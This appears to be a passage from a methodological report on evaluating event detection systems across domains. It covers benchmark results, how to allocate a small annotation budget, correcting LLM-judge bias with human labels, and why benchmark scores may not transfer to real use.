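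This transfer also used labelled examples from the target dataset. RichERE has 38 event types, so GPT-4o may have been given up to 380 labelled examples while writing the guidelines. A developer with a new schema and no labelled examples would have to write the guidelines by hand, and on ACE05 the annotators' guidelines worked much worse than GPT-4o's. With the full training data, the model scored 84.2 without guidelines, 80.8 with GPT-4o's and 56.3 with the annotators'. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the human guidelines don't distinguish similar types clearly enough, such as moving a person and extraditing one.

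The effect of guidelines depended on both the dataset and the amount of training data.

| Training samples | ACE05, no guidelines | ACE05, guidelines | RichERE, no guidelines | RichERE, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.1 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 27.4 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 | 60.3 | 36.3 | 67.2 |
| All | 84.2 | 80.8 | 42.3 | 75.4 |

Oddly, the ACE05 model scored higher with 100 samples than with 2,000 when it had no guidelines. The figures for 100 samples are averages over three runs, and the reversal suggests that results vary considerably from run to run, so the small differences in the first row mean little. The large gains with 2,000 samples are more convincing because they appear in both datasets. But these results give no clear evidence that guidelines would help a team that can label only 100 sentences.

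### "Cross-domain" systems tested on familiar domains

Some recent systems are called "cross-domain" because they work in several domains, not because they have been tested on a new one. In *A Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Generative Framework with Explicit Task and Domain Conditioning*, Liang, Adjali and Sonntag (2026) trained a single small model, T5-base, on six event extraction datasets at once. A short label before each text, such as "Domain: Geneva", indicates which dataset's event types to use. They compared this joint model with six separate ones, each trained on one dataset.

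| Dataset | Separate model | Joint model | GPT-4o-mini, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genia2013 | 40.5 | 61.0 | 8.8 |
| WikiEvents | 38.0 | 44.8 | 12.7 |
| M2E2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 34.2 |
| CASIE | 65.3 | 67.4 | 5.6 |
| RAMS | 30.6 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| GENEVA | 81.2 | 79.5 | 2.0 |

The scores are again trigger-classification F1. Joint training helped on four datasets, most of all on Genia2013, which has only 420 training documents. But the separate model was weak on Genia2013, and OneIE, an older system trained on that dataset alone, had reached 74.3. The study shows that one model can handle several known domains, but not how it would do on a new one, because all six datasets were in the training data.

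GPT-4o-mini's very low score on RAMS partly reflects the dataset's design. The annotators marked only one event in each passage, so a model that correctly finds three has two of them counted as errors. The joint model had learned from thousands of examples which event to pick, and its identification F1 was 79.4. It still often failed to name the exact type among RAMS's 139. When Liang and colleagues scored only the broadest level of the type, such as "contact" in "contact_negotiate_meet", F1 rose from about 31 to 77.

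Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, present a system that answers six questions about each event (who, when, where, what, why and how) instead of using an event schema. A language model proposes the events and answers the first four questions, using suggestions from a small trained model. The small model then answers "why" and "how" by itself. They tested the system with four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on nine datasets in Chinese, English and Spanish. Its average F1 was 52.4. OneKE, the next best method without labelled examples in its prompt, scored 46.6, and a plain prompt scored 41.5.

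The test included the 722 documents used to train the small model, a tenth of each dataset. If F1 were a simple average over documents, a perfect score on those 722 would imply a score of about 47 on the rest, barely above OneKE's. The overlap probably had a much smaller effect than that, but reporting scores without those documents would have settled the question. As in the study by Liang and colleagues, the trained part of the system had already been trained on every domain in the test.

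The labels could also favour the system, because for seven of the nine datasets, AI agents produced or revised the annotations by following the same principles as the system. People then checked these annotations. On the other two datasets, which only people labelled, the system still beat the best other method given the same input by 0.7 to 8.6 points, depending on the language model.

Finding the right events seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On Chinese military news, the system scored 51.6 with Qwen3.5-9B. When given the trigger of every event and one worked example, it scored 74.4. A user's documents wouldn't come with marked triggers, so the first score is more relevant.

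### Which results can be compared?

Three of these studies tested versions of GPT-3.5, and their results show that a score means little without details of the set-up. On ACE05, Ma and colleagues measured an F1 of 38.9 with two examples per type. Parekh and colleagues measured 36.2 with a single prompt and no examples, and 41.7 with their three-step method. Averaged over many datasets, the model scored about 12 in *TextEE* with up to 16 examples in the prompt, and 21.4 in the study by Parekh and colleagues with none. The datasets, prompts and model versions differed between these two averages, and Parekh and colleagues had added a checking step to the single prompt, so the gap doesn't show that examples make the model worse.

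A similar problem affects trained models. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 84.2 on ACE05 is 13 points above the best result in *TextEE*. Srivastava and colleagues split the data the same way as *TextEE* but scored the answers differently, by running the model's output as program code and comparing the resulting events, so some of the 13 points may come from the scoring rather than a better model.

The studies differ even more in what they tested and in how many target labels they used:

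| Study | Kind of transfer | Labels from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Pretraining; class | 3 to 12 per event type, including development examples |
| *TextEE*, prompted models | Pretraining | 2 to 64 examples in the prompt |
| Parekh and colleagues | Pretraining | None |
| Calderon and colleagues | Domain | None for the transferred systems |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Class, with many similar types | Up to 10 positive examples per type, used to write guidelines |
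| Zhang and colleagues | Class; class and domain together | None |
| Liang and colleagues | None | The full training sets |
| Jiang and colleagues | None for the trained part | A tenth of the documents |

No two rows describe the same test, so they can't be used to rank all these systems. Across the studies, training on labels from the target dataset was usually the most effective approach to event detection, at least with more than a handful of labels per event type. Adding examples to a prompt appears to have done much less for the older models. ChatGPT gained almost nothing, and going from 2 to 64 examples raised Mixtral's score by only 4.4 points.

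None of these studies measured how well the strongest models of late 2026 detect events. Jiang and colleagues used two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol to annotate documents and GPT-6-Astra to review the annotations, but didn't include either among the models they scored. The older results therefore don't describe current models, which may well be much better at telling similar event types apart. Greater ability is less likely to remove errors caused by a dataset's arbitrary conventions, such as which word counts as the trigger, because a model can't work out these conventions from the text alone.

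## How should a small annotation budget be spent?

Labelled examples can teach a system a dataset's conventions, but a team also needs some to test what the system has learned. Suppose the security team has the budget for 240 test labels. It could cover more event types, label more mentions of each type, try more support sets or ask a second person to label the same items. The best choice depends on the claim the team wants to make and on which source of variation adds the most uncertainty to that claim.

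### More event types or more items per type?

Assume, as in the earlier example, that the system's average accuracy is 60% and that its true accuracy varies between types with a standard deviation of 20 points. With T types and n items of each, the standard error of the average is

√((0.04 + 0.20/n) / T)

where 0.04 is the variance between types and 0.20 is the average variance within them. Eight types with 30 items each give √(0.0467/8), or 7.6 points. Multiplying by 2.365, the t value for eight types, gives an interval of ±18 points. For 24 types with 10 items each, the standard error is √(0.06/24) = 5.0 points and the t value is 2.069, so the interval is ±10.

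| Event types | Items per type | Interval for the average over types | Wilson interval for one type that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | ±33 points | 47% to 71% |
| 8 | 30 | ±18 points | 42% to 75% |
| 12 | 20 | ±14 points | 39% to 78% |
| 24 | 10 | ±10 points | 31% to 83% |
| 48 | 5 | ±8 points | 23% to 88% |

Covering more types helps less when the types are more similar. If the standard deviation between types were 5 points, going from 8 types to 24 would narrow the interval only from about ±9 to ±7.

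The last column shows the cost of testing more types. With ten mentions of ransom attacks, the team can't tell whether the system is good at finding them or barely adequate. Extreme scores are also misleading. If a type scores 30% on ten items, part of the shortfall is probably bad luck, and the best estimate of its true accuracy is

0.60 − 0.30 × 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20/10) = 40%

With 30 items, the estimate would be 34%. A team that ranks 24 types by such scores will therefore overestimate how bad the worst ones are.

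A team that cares most about one type can divide its labels unevenly. With 56 labels for ransom attacks and eight for each of 23 other types, the interval for the average is still about ±11 points, and the interval for ransom attacks is about ±12.

New types also cost more than their test labels, because each needs support examples and a definition, and someone has to find mentions of it. If setting up a type costs as much as c labels, the standard error is smallest when

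n = √(c × 0.20/0.04)

If each type needs five support examples and no other setup, the best number of test examples per type, n, is 5. A budget of 280 labels would then cover 28 types, with five support and five test examples each, and the interval would be ±11 points. With 30 test examples per type, the same budget would cover eight types, and the interval would be ±18 points. If setting up a type uses as much of the budget as 20 labels, the best n is 10.

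### More support sets

None of these intervals accounts for the variation that comes from which examples are drawn for the support set. If the average score varies across support sets with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what Ma and colleagues found for a fine-tuned classifier on ACE05, the standard error of the 24-type design rises from 5.0 to √(5.0² + 4²) = 6.4 points.

A second support set of five examples per type would take 120 more labels and reduce the standard error to about 5.7 points. Spending those labels on eight more types would reduce it to about 5.9. The precision is nearly the same, but only the second support set would give the team any idea of how much the score depends on which examples are chosen.

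The team can also test several support sets without buying more labels. It already has 15 labelled examples of each type, five for support and ten for testing. It can divide them into three groups of five, let the system learn from each group in turn and test it on the other ten. The average of the three results has a standard error of roughly 5.3 points. The three runs share test items, so they aren't independent.

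### Second annotations

A second label on the same item shows whether annotators agree, but it gives less information about the system than a label on a new item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each additional label improved predictions of the annotators' votes in three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. In one of them, IEMOCAP, the first additional label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221, and the gains declined similarly in the other two. When the researchers simulated fixed budgets, spreading labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. They caution that this isn't a rule for every project.

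It can fail when disagreement is what researchers want to measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) varied the number of responses per item within a fixed total. On DICES and D3code, datasets about unsafe and offensive language, some measures could detect a difference with 1,000 responses in total, but they needed 40 to 100 responses per item, which limits the test to 10 to 25 items.

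Event detection usually needs one agreed label per item, so labelling a small sample twice is a better use of the budget than labelling everything twice. If the team labels 200 items once and 40 of them again, the interval for the 24-type design widens only from about ±10 to ±11 points. Labelling everything twice would leave 120 items and an interval of ±12. Agreement on 35 of the 40 items would put the true agreement rate between 74% and 95%, which is imprecise but enough to reveal a badly ambiguous guideline.

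### How FLEX settled on 90 episodes

Bragg and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they designed FLEX, except that their scarce resource was computing time. They had to choose between many episodes with few test items and few episodes with many. Their method, Sample Size Design, looks for the combination that gives accurate and narrow confidence intervals at an affordable cost. The cost of a test is

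C = E × (a + bD)

where E is the number of episodes, D the average number of test items in each, a the cost of preparing the model for an episode and b the cost of labelling one item. They proceeded as follows:

1. They timed UniFew. Training it on one episode's examples took 95 to 98 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), while labelling an item took a fraction of a second.
2. For budgets from 24 to 84 GPU-hours and between 5 and 150 episodes, they calculated how many items per episode the budget allowed.
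3. They simulated each combination 1,000 times. In each run, they drew a true accuracy for every episode from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, then generated right and wrong answers.
4. They calculated a 95% bootstrap interval from the episode scores and recorded its width and whether it contained the overall accuracy. They repeated all this for overall accuracies from 30% to 95%.

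At every budget, coverage came within one percentage point of 95% only with more than 60 episodes. Earlier benchmarks with one, five or ten episodes were therefore likely to give inaccurate and wide intervals, while 1,000 episodes would take too much compute for models that need training each time. The smallest budget that met the coverage requirement was 36 GPU-hours. Raising it to 48 made the intervals 13% narrower, and the next increase narrowed them by only another 9%, so Bragg and colleagues stopped at 48. The best design at that budget had 90 episodes with about 470 items each.

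The simulation assumed too little variation between episodes. When Bragg and colleagues ran UniFew without meta-training, the standard deviation between few-shot episodes exceeded 5 points on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the movie-review dataset MR, the standard deviation was 10.5 points and the confidence interval was ±2.2 points, about twice as wide as a standard deviation of 5 would give.

An annotation team can follow FLEX's procedure using its own costs and a between-type variance from an older dataset, but it can't simply copy its figure of 90 episodes. FLEX drew its episodes from existing datasets with between 500 and about 114,000 test examples, so an extra episode needed computing time but no new labels.

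### Combining human and machine labels

A language model acting as a judge can check thousands of a system's answers for little money, but its judgements may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses a small set of human labels to correct this bias. For an average, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula as

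estimate = (λ/U) Σ gⱼ + (1/L) Σ (zᵢ − λgᵢ)

Here z is a person's score for an item and g is the machine's. The first sum covers U items that only the machine has scored, and the second covers L items that both have scored. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the machine's scores, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human scores. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the machine's scores are biased.

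Suppose the security team wants to know what share of the system's event labels are right. A judge checks 1,040 of them, and a person also checks 40, chosen at random. The judge accepts 70% of the other 1,000. On the 40 shared items, the results are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 23 | 1 |
| Person rejects | 6 | 10 |

The person accepts 24 of the 40 (60%) and the judge accepts 29 (72.5%), so the judge appears to be 12.5 points too lenient. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 70 − 12.5 = 57.5%. To find its uncertainty, the team takes the difference between the two scores on each shared item, which is 1 once, −1 six times and otherwise 0. The variance of these differences is 0.159, so the standard error is

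√(0.159/40 + 0.21/1000) = 0.065

This gives an interval of ±13 points, compared with ±15 from the 40 human labels alone. The judge's own score of 70% would have an interval of ±3, but that interval does not account for the judge's bias.

If the judge's answers were unrelated to the person's, setting λ = 1 would give a worse estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adjusts λ to the data. In the example, the best value is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 58% ± 12 points.

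Arawjo expresses the benefit as the number of human labels that would give the same precision:

effective labels = L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

N is the total number of items the judge has scored, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the person's. In the example, ρ² is 0.41, so the 40 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 66 would without the judge.

| ρ² | What 40 human labels are worth when the judge scores 1,040 items |
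|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 65 |
| 0.6 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 173 |

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using, because in some simulations the gain at that level was only 6%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and an R package for calculating, before labelling starts, how many human and machine labels a team needs.

Extra machine labels are no substitute for testing a wider range of event types, because even perfect labels would leave the uncertainty that comes from testing only eight.

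### When the correction fails

*PPI++* uses the human labels both to measure the judge's bias and to set λ. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) found that with very few labels, the method can do worse than using the human labels alone. They compare setting λ to fitting a regression line through a handful of points, where the slope can be far off by chance, and they propose more stable ways to estimate it.

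Arawjo's package, evalstats, pulls λ towards a more stable value when there are few labels. It still applies its minimum of 15 human labels to each condition, such as each system being compared, and Arawjo advises at least 30. At 30 labels per event type, separate corrected scores for eight event types would take 240 human labels, the team's whole budget.

A small sample can also hide the judge's errors entirely. If the judge and the person agree on all 15 items, the method treats the judge as perfect. As a precaution, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to each condition, on which the judge errs once in each direction.

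How the team chooses the items also matters. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested the method on housing prices and found that reusing the model's training data for the correction made the intervals too narrow. The security team therefore can't correct the judge with the same examples it used to write the judge's prompt. Song and colleagues also found that every method, including using the human labels alone, gave biased estimates when an item's chance of being labelled depended on the missing answer itself. An annotator who skips confusing reports could cause this problem.

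### Why high agreement does not make raw judge scores safe

Many researchers check that a judge agrees with people on a sample, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice on comparisons with no real difference. With ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common at agreement between about 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the normal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong judgements, higher agreement reduced the risk, but with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81, about 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist.

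This is probably because random errors in a poor judge's scores hide its bias, whereas a consistent judge makes a small bias look like a real effect. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, but a judge wrongly accepts 3% of system A's answers and wrongly rejects 1% of system B's. The judge agrees with people 98% of the time, yet puts A ahead by 4 points. With 5,000 answers from each system, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the false lead looks highly significant.

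Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six language models scored the essays, and their average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample of 120 essays, 30 per topic. The raw model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The models' main error was scoring essays on one topic too high. After correction with the human ratings of the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, it produced a significant result 5% of the time, the expected rate when there is no real difference.

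Event detection could easily have the same problem. A judge might be lenient towards long triggers, for example, and so favour systems that produce them.

### Disagreement between judges

If a team relies on raw judge scores, the choice of judge also limits how well it can compare systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* divides the error in a comparison into four parts:

error variance = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

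The numbers of items, judges and repeated runs are nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ. The term σ²ₛᵢ is how much the systems' relative scores change from item to item, and σ²ₛⱼ is how much they change from judge to judge. The other two terms cover combinations of system, item and judge, and random variation between runs. As the number of items grows, every term shrinks except σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ. With one judge, reliability (the share of variance that reflects real differences between systems) therefore can't exceed

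σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

where σ²ₛ is the true variance between systems. The study estimated this limit from 350,000 judgements, in which the judges rated single answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Its main panel had six current models. A larger panel added a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a second copy of one of the six.

| Source of the items | Limit for one judge, six-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8 | Limit for one judge, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.8 |
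|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Items selected because systems differed on them | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The numbers of judges are for 30 items and three runs. On MT-Bench, a single judge from the six-judge panel couldn't reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of items. On the other three sets it could, so how much the limit matters in practice depends on the judges and the items.

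The limit depends even more on what the judges have to do. When they chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, the limit rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the bottom of its interval, 0.934, is above every limit in the table. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to present each pair in both orders.

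A team using a machine judge to compare two systems should have people check a random sample of both systems' answers. The judge may favour one system, and having it score more items won't remove that preference, but the team can use human labels to measure it. If only one person checks the answers, that person's reading of the guidelines could also favour one system.

### Can a model replace an annotator?

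A team may prefer to let a model do some of the annotation itself. The Alt-Test, an earlier method for deciding whether this is justified, leaves out each human annotator in turn and tests whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. It requires the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement, which 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet. Their test works as follows:

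1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
3. Replace one human label per item with the model's label and calculate the agreement again.
4. Allow a small loss, equal to 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so agreement may fall to 0.67.
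5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if agreement stays within the margin in at least about 95% of the samples.

In simulations with known right answers, models that were better annotators than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Models that were worse than the humans passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the best of up to five prompts was chosen after seeing the results. Results differed greatly between datasets, so a pass on one task is little evidence about another.

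Omar and colleagues conclude that about 100 items are often enough. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

One hundred items with three human labels each come to 300 labels, more than the security team's entire budget. The test makes sense for a project that will label thousands of items, but not for one that needs only 240. Passing it also doesn't make the model's labels safe for comparing systems. The test measures agreement across all items together, so a model could pass and still favour one system's answers. The team would still need the correction with human labels.

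### Predicting performance in a new domain from ten examples

Sometimes a team only needs to know which of several existing systems will work best on its documents. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) tested whether ten labelled examples from a new domain could answer this. They used small models from that period, such as RoBERTa, that scored similarly on familiar data but differently on the new data. They drew 400 to 500 sets of ten examples and counted how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly.

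Comparing accuracy on the ten examples worked well for ranking versions of the same model that had seen different amounts of data from the new domain. It gave the right order 82% to 91% of the time on three realistic tests. The models' confidence in their answers was much less useful.

Singhal and colleagues also tried attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's answer. On one test, the models tended to treat two sentences as paraphrases whenever they contained the same words, even in a different order, so the researchers measured how much weight each model gave to the swapped words. The best measure improved the ranking from 88.7% to 91.4% on this test, and from 81.6% to 87.1% on another. But the researchers designed these measures knowing which shortcut each dataset targeted, and a team working in an unfamiliar domain wouldn't know which measure to trust.

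Ranking different kinds of model was harder. Accuracy on ten examples gave the right order only 61% of the time. Some attribution measures did better on average, but on individual pairs they often ranked the same model higher every time, whether or not it was better. With only three pairs per dataset, a measure could also do well by luck.

The high success rates partly reflect large differences between the models. For two models with 95% and 98% accuracy, comparing accuracy on ten examples gave the right order only 58% of the time. For two systems with more typical true accuracies of 60% and 70%, a simple calculation shows that the better one would score higher on ten examples about two times in three, assuming independent errors and counting each tie as half a win.

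The MMLU-Pro results described earlier showed that newer models are also hard to rank from small samples. The security team could use ten labelled reports to discard any system that clearly fails, then use the remaining labels to compare the others.

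## Why does success on one benchmark not establish success in the wild?

With careful labelling, the security team can measure how well a system handles the team's own cybersecurity reports. Developers usually want to claim more, for example that a system scoring 60% on eight held-out event types "detects new events in the wild". That claim also covers court records, forum posts and other kinds of text on which nobody has tested the system.

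### The steps from a score to a claim

Psychologists have long had to justify what they conclude from test scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply their method to machine learning. A conclusion follows from a score only with the help of further assumptions:

M(F) ∧ A → I

A conclusion drawn from the measured performance of a set of models also depends on assumptions. The tester lists these assumptions, looks for evidence for and against each one, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. If one assumption fails, the conclusion is unsupported, even if there is good evidence for the others.

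The developer's claim needs at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence it needs | What the cybersecurity test offers |
|---|---|---|
| The items represent the benchmark's own domain | Enough independent items, drawn at random and absent from the model's training data | 120 mentions of eight event types |
| That domain represents other domains | Scores on datasets from other domains | Nothing |
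| The score measures the named ability | A definition of the ability, items that cover it, and agreement with other tests of it | Agreement with one set of annotators |
| The conditions of use match the test | A trial with the user's documents, software and staff | Nothing, since every item was an event |

Contamination and small samples threaten the first assumption. The second can fail even when the new domain is almost identical to the old one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt it by following the original procedure for collecting pictures, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, probably because of subtle differences in the collection process.

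Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the decision to use a model as a separate step, because it also depends on what people stand to lose or gain by acting on the model's output. A system that misses four attacks in ten might be good enough for a weekly summary of the news but not for an alarm.

### Predicting the score on a new benchmark

A score on one benchmark can't show how much scores vary between benchmarks. The formula for the sample standard deviation divides by the number of scores minus one, which is zero when there is only one benchmark. Adding items to that benchmark doesn't help, because it still gives only one score.

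With several benchmarks, a team can calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the score on the next one. For n benchmarks with an average score m and a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root allows for the new benchmark being easier or harder than average, and the 1/n allows for uncertainty in the average itself. The value of t depends on n and is 2.776 for five benchmarks.

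GPT-4o's results with the three-step method of Parekh and colleagues make a good example. Its trigger-classification F1 was 54.9 on ACE05, 37.3 on SPEED, 32.2 on MAVEN, 35.4 on GENIA and 28.4 on FewEvent. The average is 37.6 and the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the half-width of the interval is

2.776 × 10 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 30 points

Given the scores on five benchmarks, the predicted score on a sixth is anywhere from about 7 to 68. The score on the sixth, CASIE, was 16.7, which is within that range but 38 points below the score on ACE05.

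The next table keeps the standard deviation at 10 points and changes the number of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks tested | 95% interval for the average over all such benchmarks | 95% interval for the next benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | ±25 points | ±50 points |
| 5 | ±12 points | ±30 points |
| 10 | ±7 points | ±24 points |
| 20 | ±5 points | ±21 points |

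Testing on more benchmarks gives a more precise estimate of the average score, but the prediction interval for a new benchmark never gets much narrower than ±20 points, because benchmarks differ. A user with one kind of document needs this wider interval.

The calculation assumes that all six benchmarks were drawn at random from the same collection, and that scores in this collection roughly follow a normal distribution. But researchers choose datasets that are public and already popular. A hospital's handwritten notes may differ from all of them, in which case the interval gives no guarantee.

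### Does the score measure the named ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. On CASIE, GPT-4o scored 16.7 when it had to identify the exact trigger words and 58.8 when only event types counted. Whether it is bad at "event detection" in cybersecurity text therefore depends on which of these tasks the developer means.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the makers of benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that didn't fit, which left 522, and 29 experts reduced these to 445. An expert then answered a set of questions about each paper's definitions, task, scoring and claims. They found that:

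- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% chose their items only from data that was easy to obtain.
- 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

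Some of these answers depend on judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also relies on what papers report, and a benchmark can predict real performance well even if its makers never discussed whether it does.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, including what the definition leaves out.
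2. Measure only that ability. If answers must be in a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Report uncertainty and compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the ability or something else.
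8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

Their example for the third is AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict performance on problems with large numbers. They also apply the whole list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for problems of that kind, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

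A benchmark can also cover less than its name suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that helps people check this. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model writes a few sample test questions for it. The tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and the same model removes those that are clearly off the subject. The table shows the share of retrieved items that a language model judged fully relevant when the task was to write a function in a particular programming language.

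| Language | Relevant share of retrieved items |
|---|---|
| Python | 87% |
| C++ | 74% |
| Rust | 48% |
| JavaScript | 35% |
| Java | 29% |
| Go | 10% |

A high "coding" score from these suites is therefore mostly evidence about ability in Python and C++. The exact percentages are less certain, because people often disagreed about whether an item was relevant. Their agreement on the main sets of queries was between 0.10 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance.

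Diddee and colleagues then ranked eight models on benchmarks made for a particular subject and on the items their tool retrieved for it. Some rankings agreed and others reversed. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on items retrieved from HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a text. The researchers identified three common causes: a change in format or scoring, a different definition of the skill, and a move from recalling facts to applying them. But the HellaSwag item they give as an example is about how to learn about ancient Hinduism, which hardly tests knowledge of the religion. The two sets may therefore have shared only a topic, in which case the reversal doesn't show that two good tests of one ability disagreed.

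Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate models' abilities statistically from many scores. The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. Models that did well on one subtask tended to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Part of this correlation reflects size, since larger models do better at most things. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average fell to 0.48.

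Kearns's "structured capabilities model" links size, ability and score in two steps:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score on a subtask = sum of (weight × ability) + error

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores can't move much. The calculation estimates five abilities for each model and a weight for each ability on each subtask. To test it, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and predicted the highest fifth of scores on the missing one. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

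A standard analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance and partly tracked size. The new model instead found two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%. But a version with transformed scores and no size term gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the transformation probably accounts for most of this change. The method is a reasonable way to check whether several tests measure something in common, but it can't show that the common factor is "reasoning" rather than, say, skill at following instructions. All 19 subtasks also came from one collection, so the results provide no evidence about performance in use.

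### When the conditions change

Even a valid test may not match the conditions of use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, changing only whether they used the API (the connection that software and most testers use) or the public chat page. All seven systems did worse on the chat page, where accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether models side with the user too readily.

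The researchers tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding published versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This made the API answers less consistent, like those on the chat page, but left the typical gap in accuracy almost unchanged. They couldn't confirm that each company ran the same version of its model in both places, so different versions may explain part of the gap.

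A model that does well on a benchmark can do worse with real users, who may leave out information that the benchmark supplies. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) discusses a medical test in which performance dropped to 34% on one measure and 44% on another when patients consulted the models in conversation. The original test assumed that users would give all the relevant information in one clear prompt and then follow the advice perfectly. Programmers' requests can be just as incomplete. In *RealSWE* (2026), seven models fixed fewer software problems when they received the sparse requests that real users write instead of the original detailed descriptions.

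*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often weren't reliably useful. The cases show that this can happen in very different fields, but not how often it happens, because they aren't a random sample of deployments.

Conditions also change when an event detection system moves from a benchmark to real use. A security team's documents, for example, might contain scanning errors and repeated email threads, and most of their sentences might not mention any event the system is meant to detect.

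### Is a failure more informative than a success?

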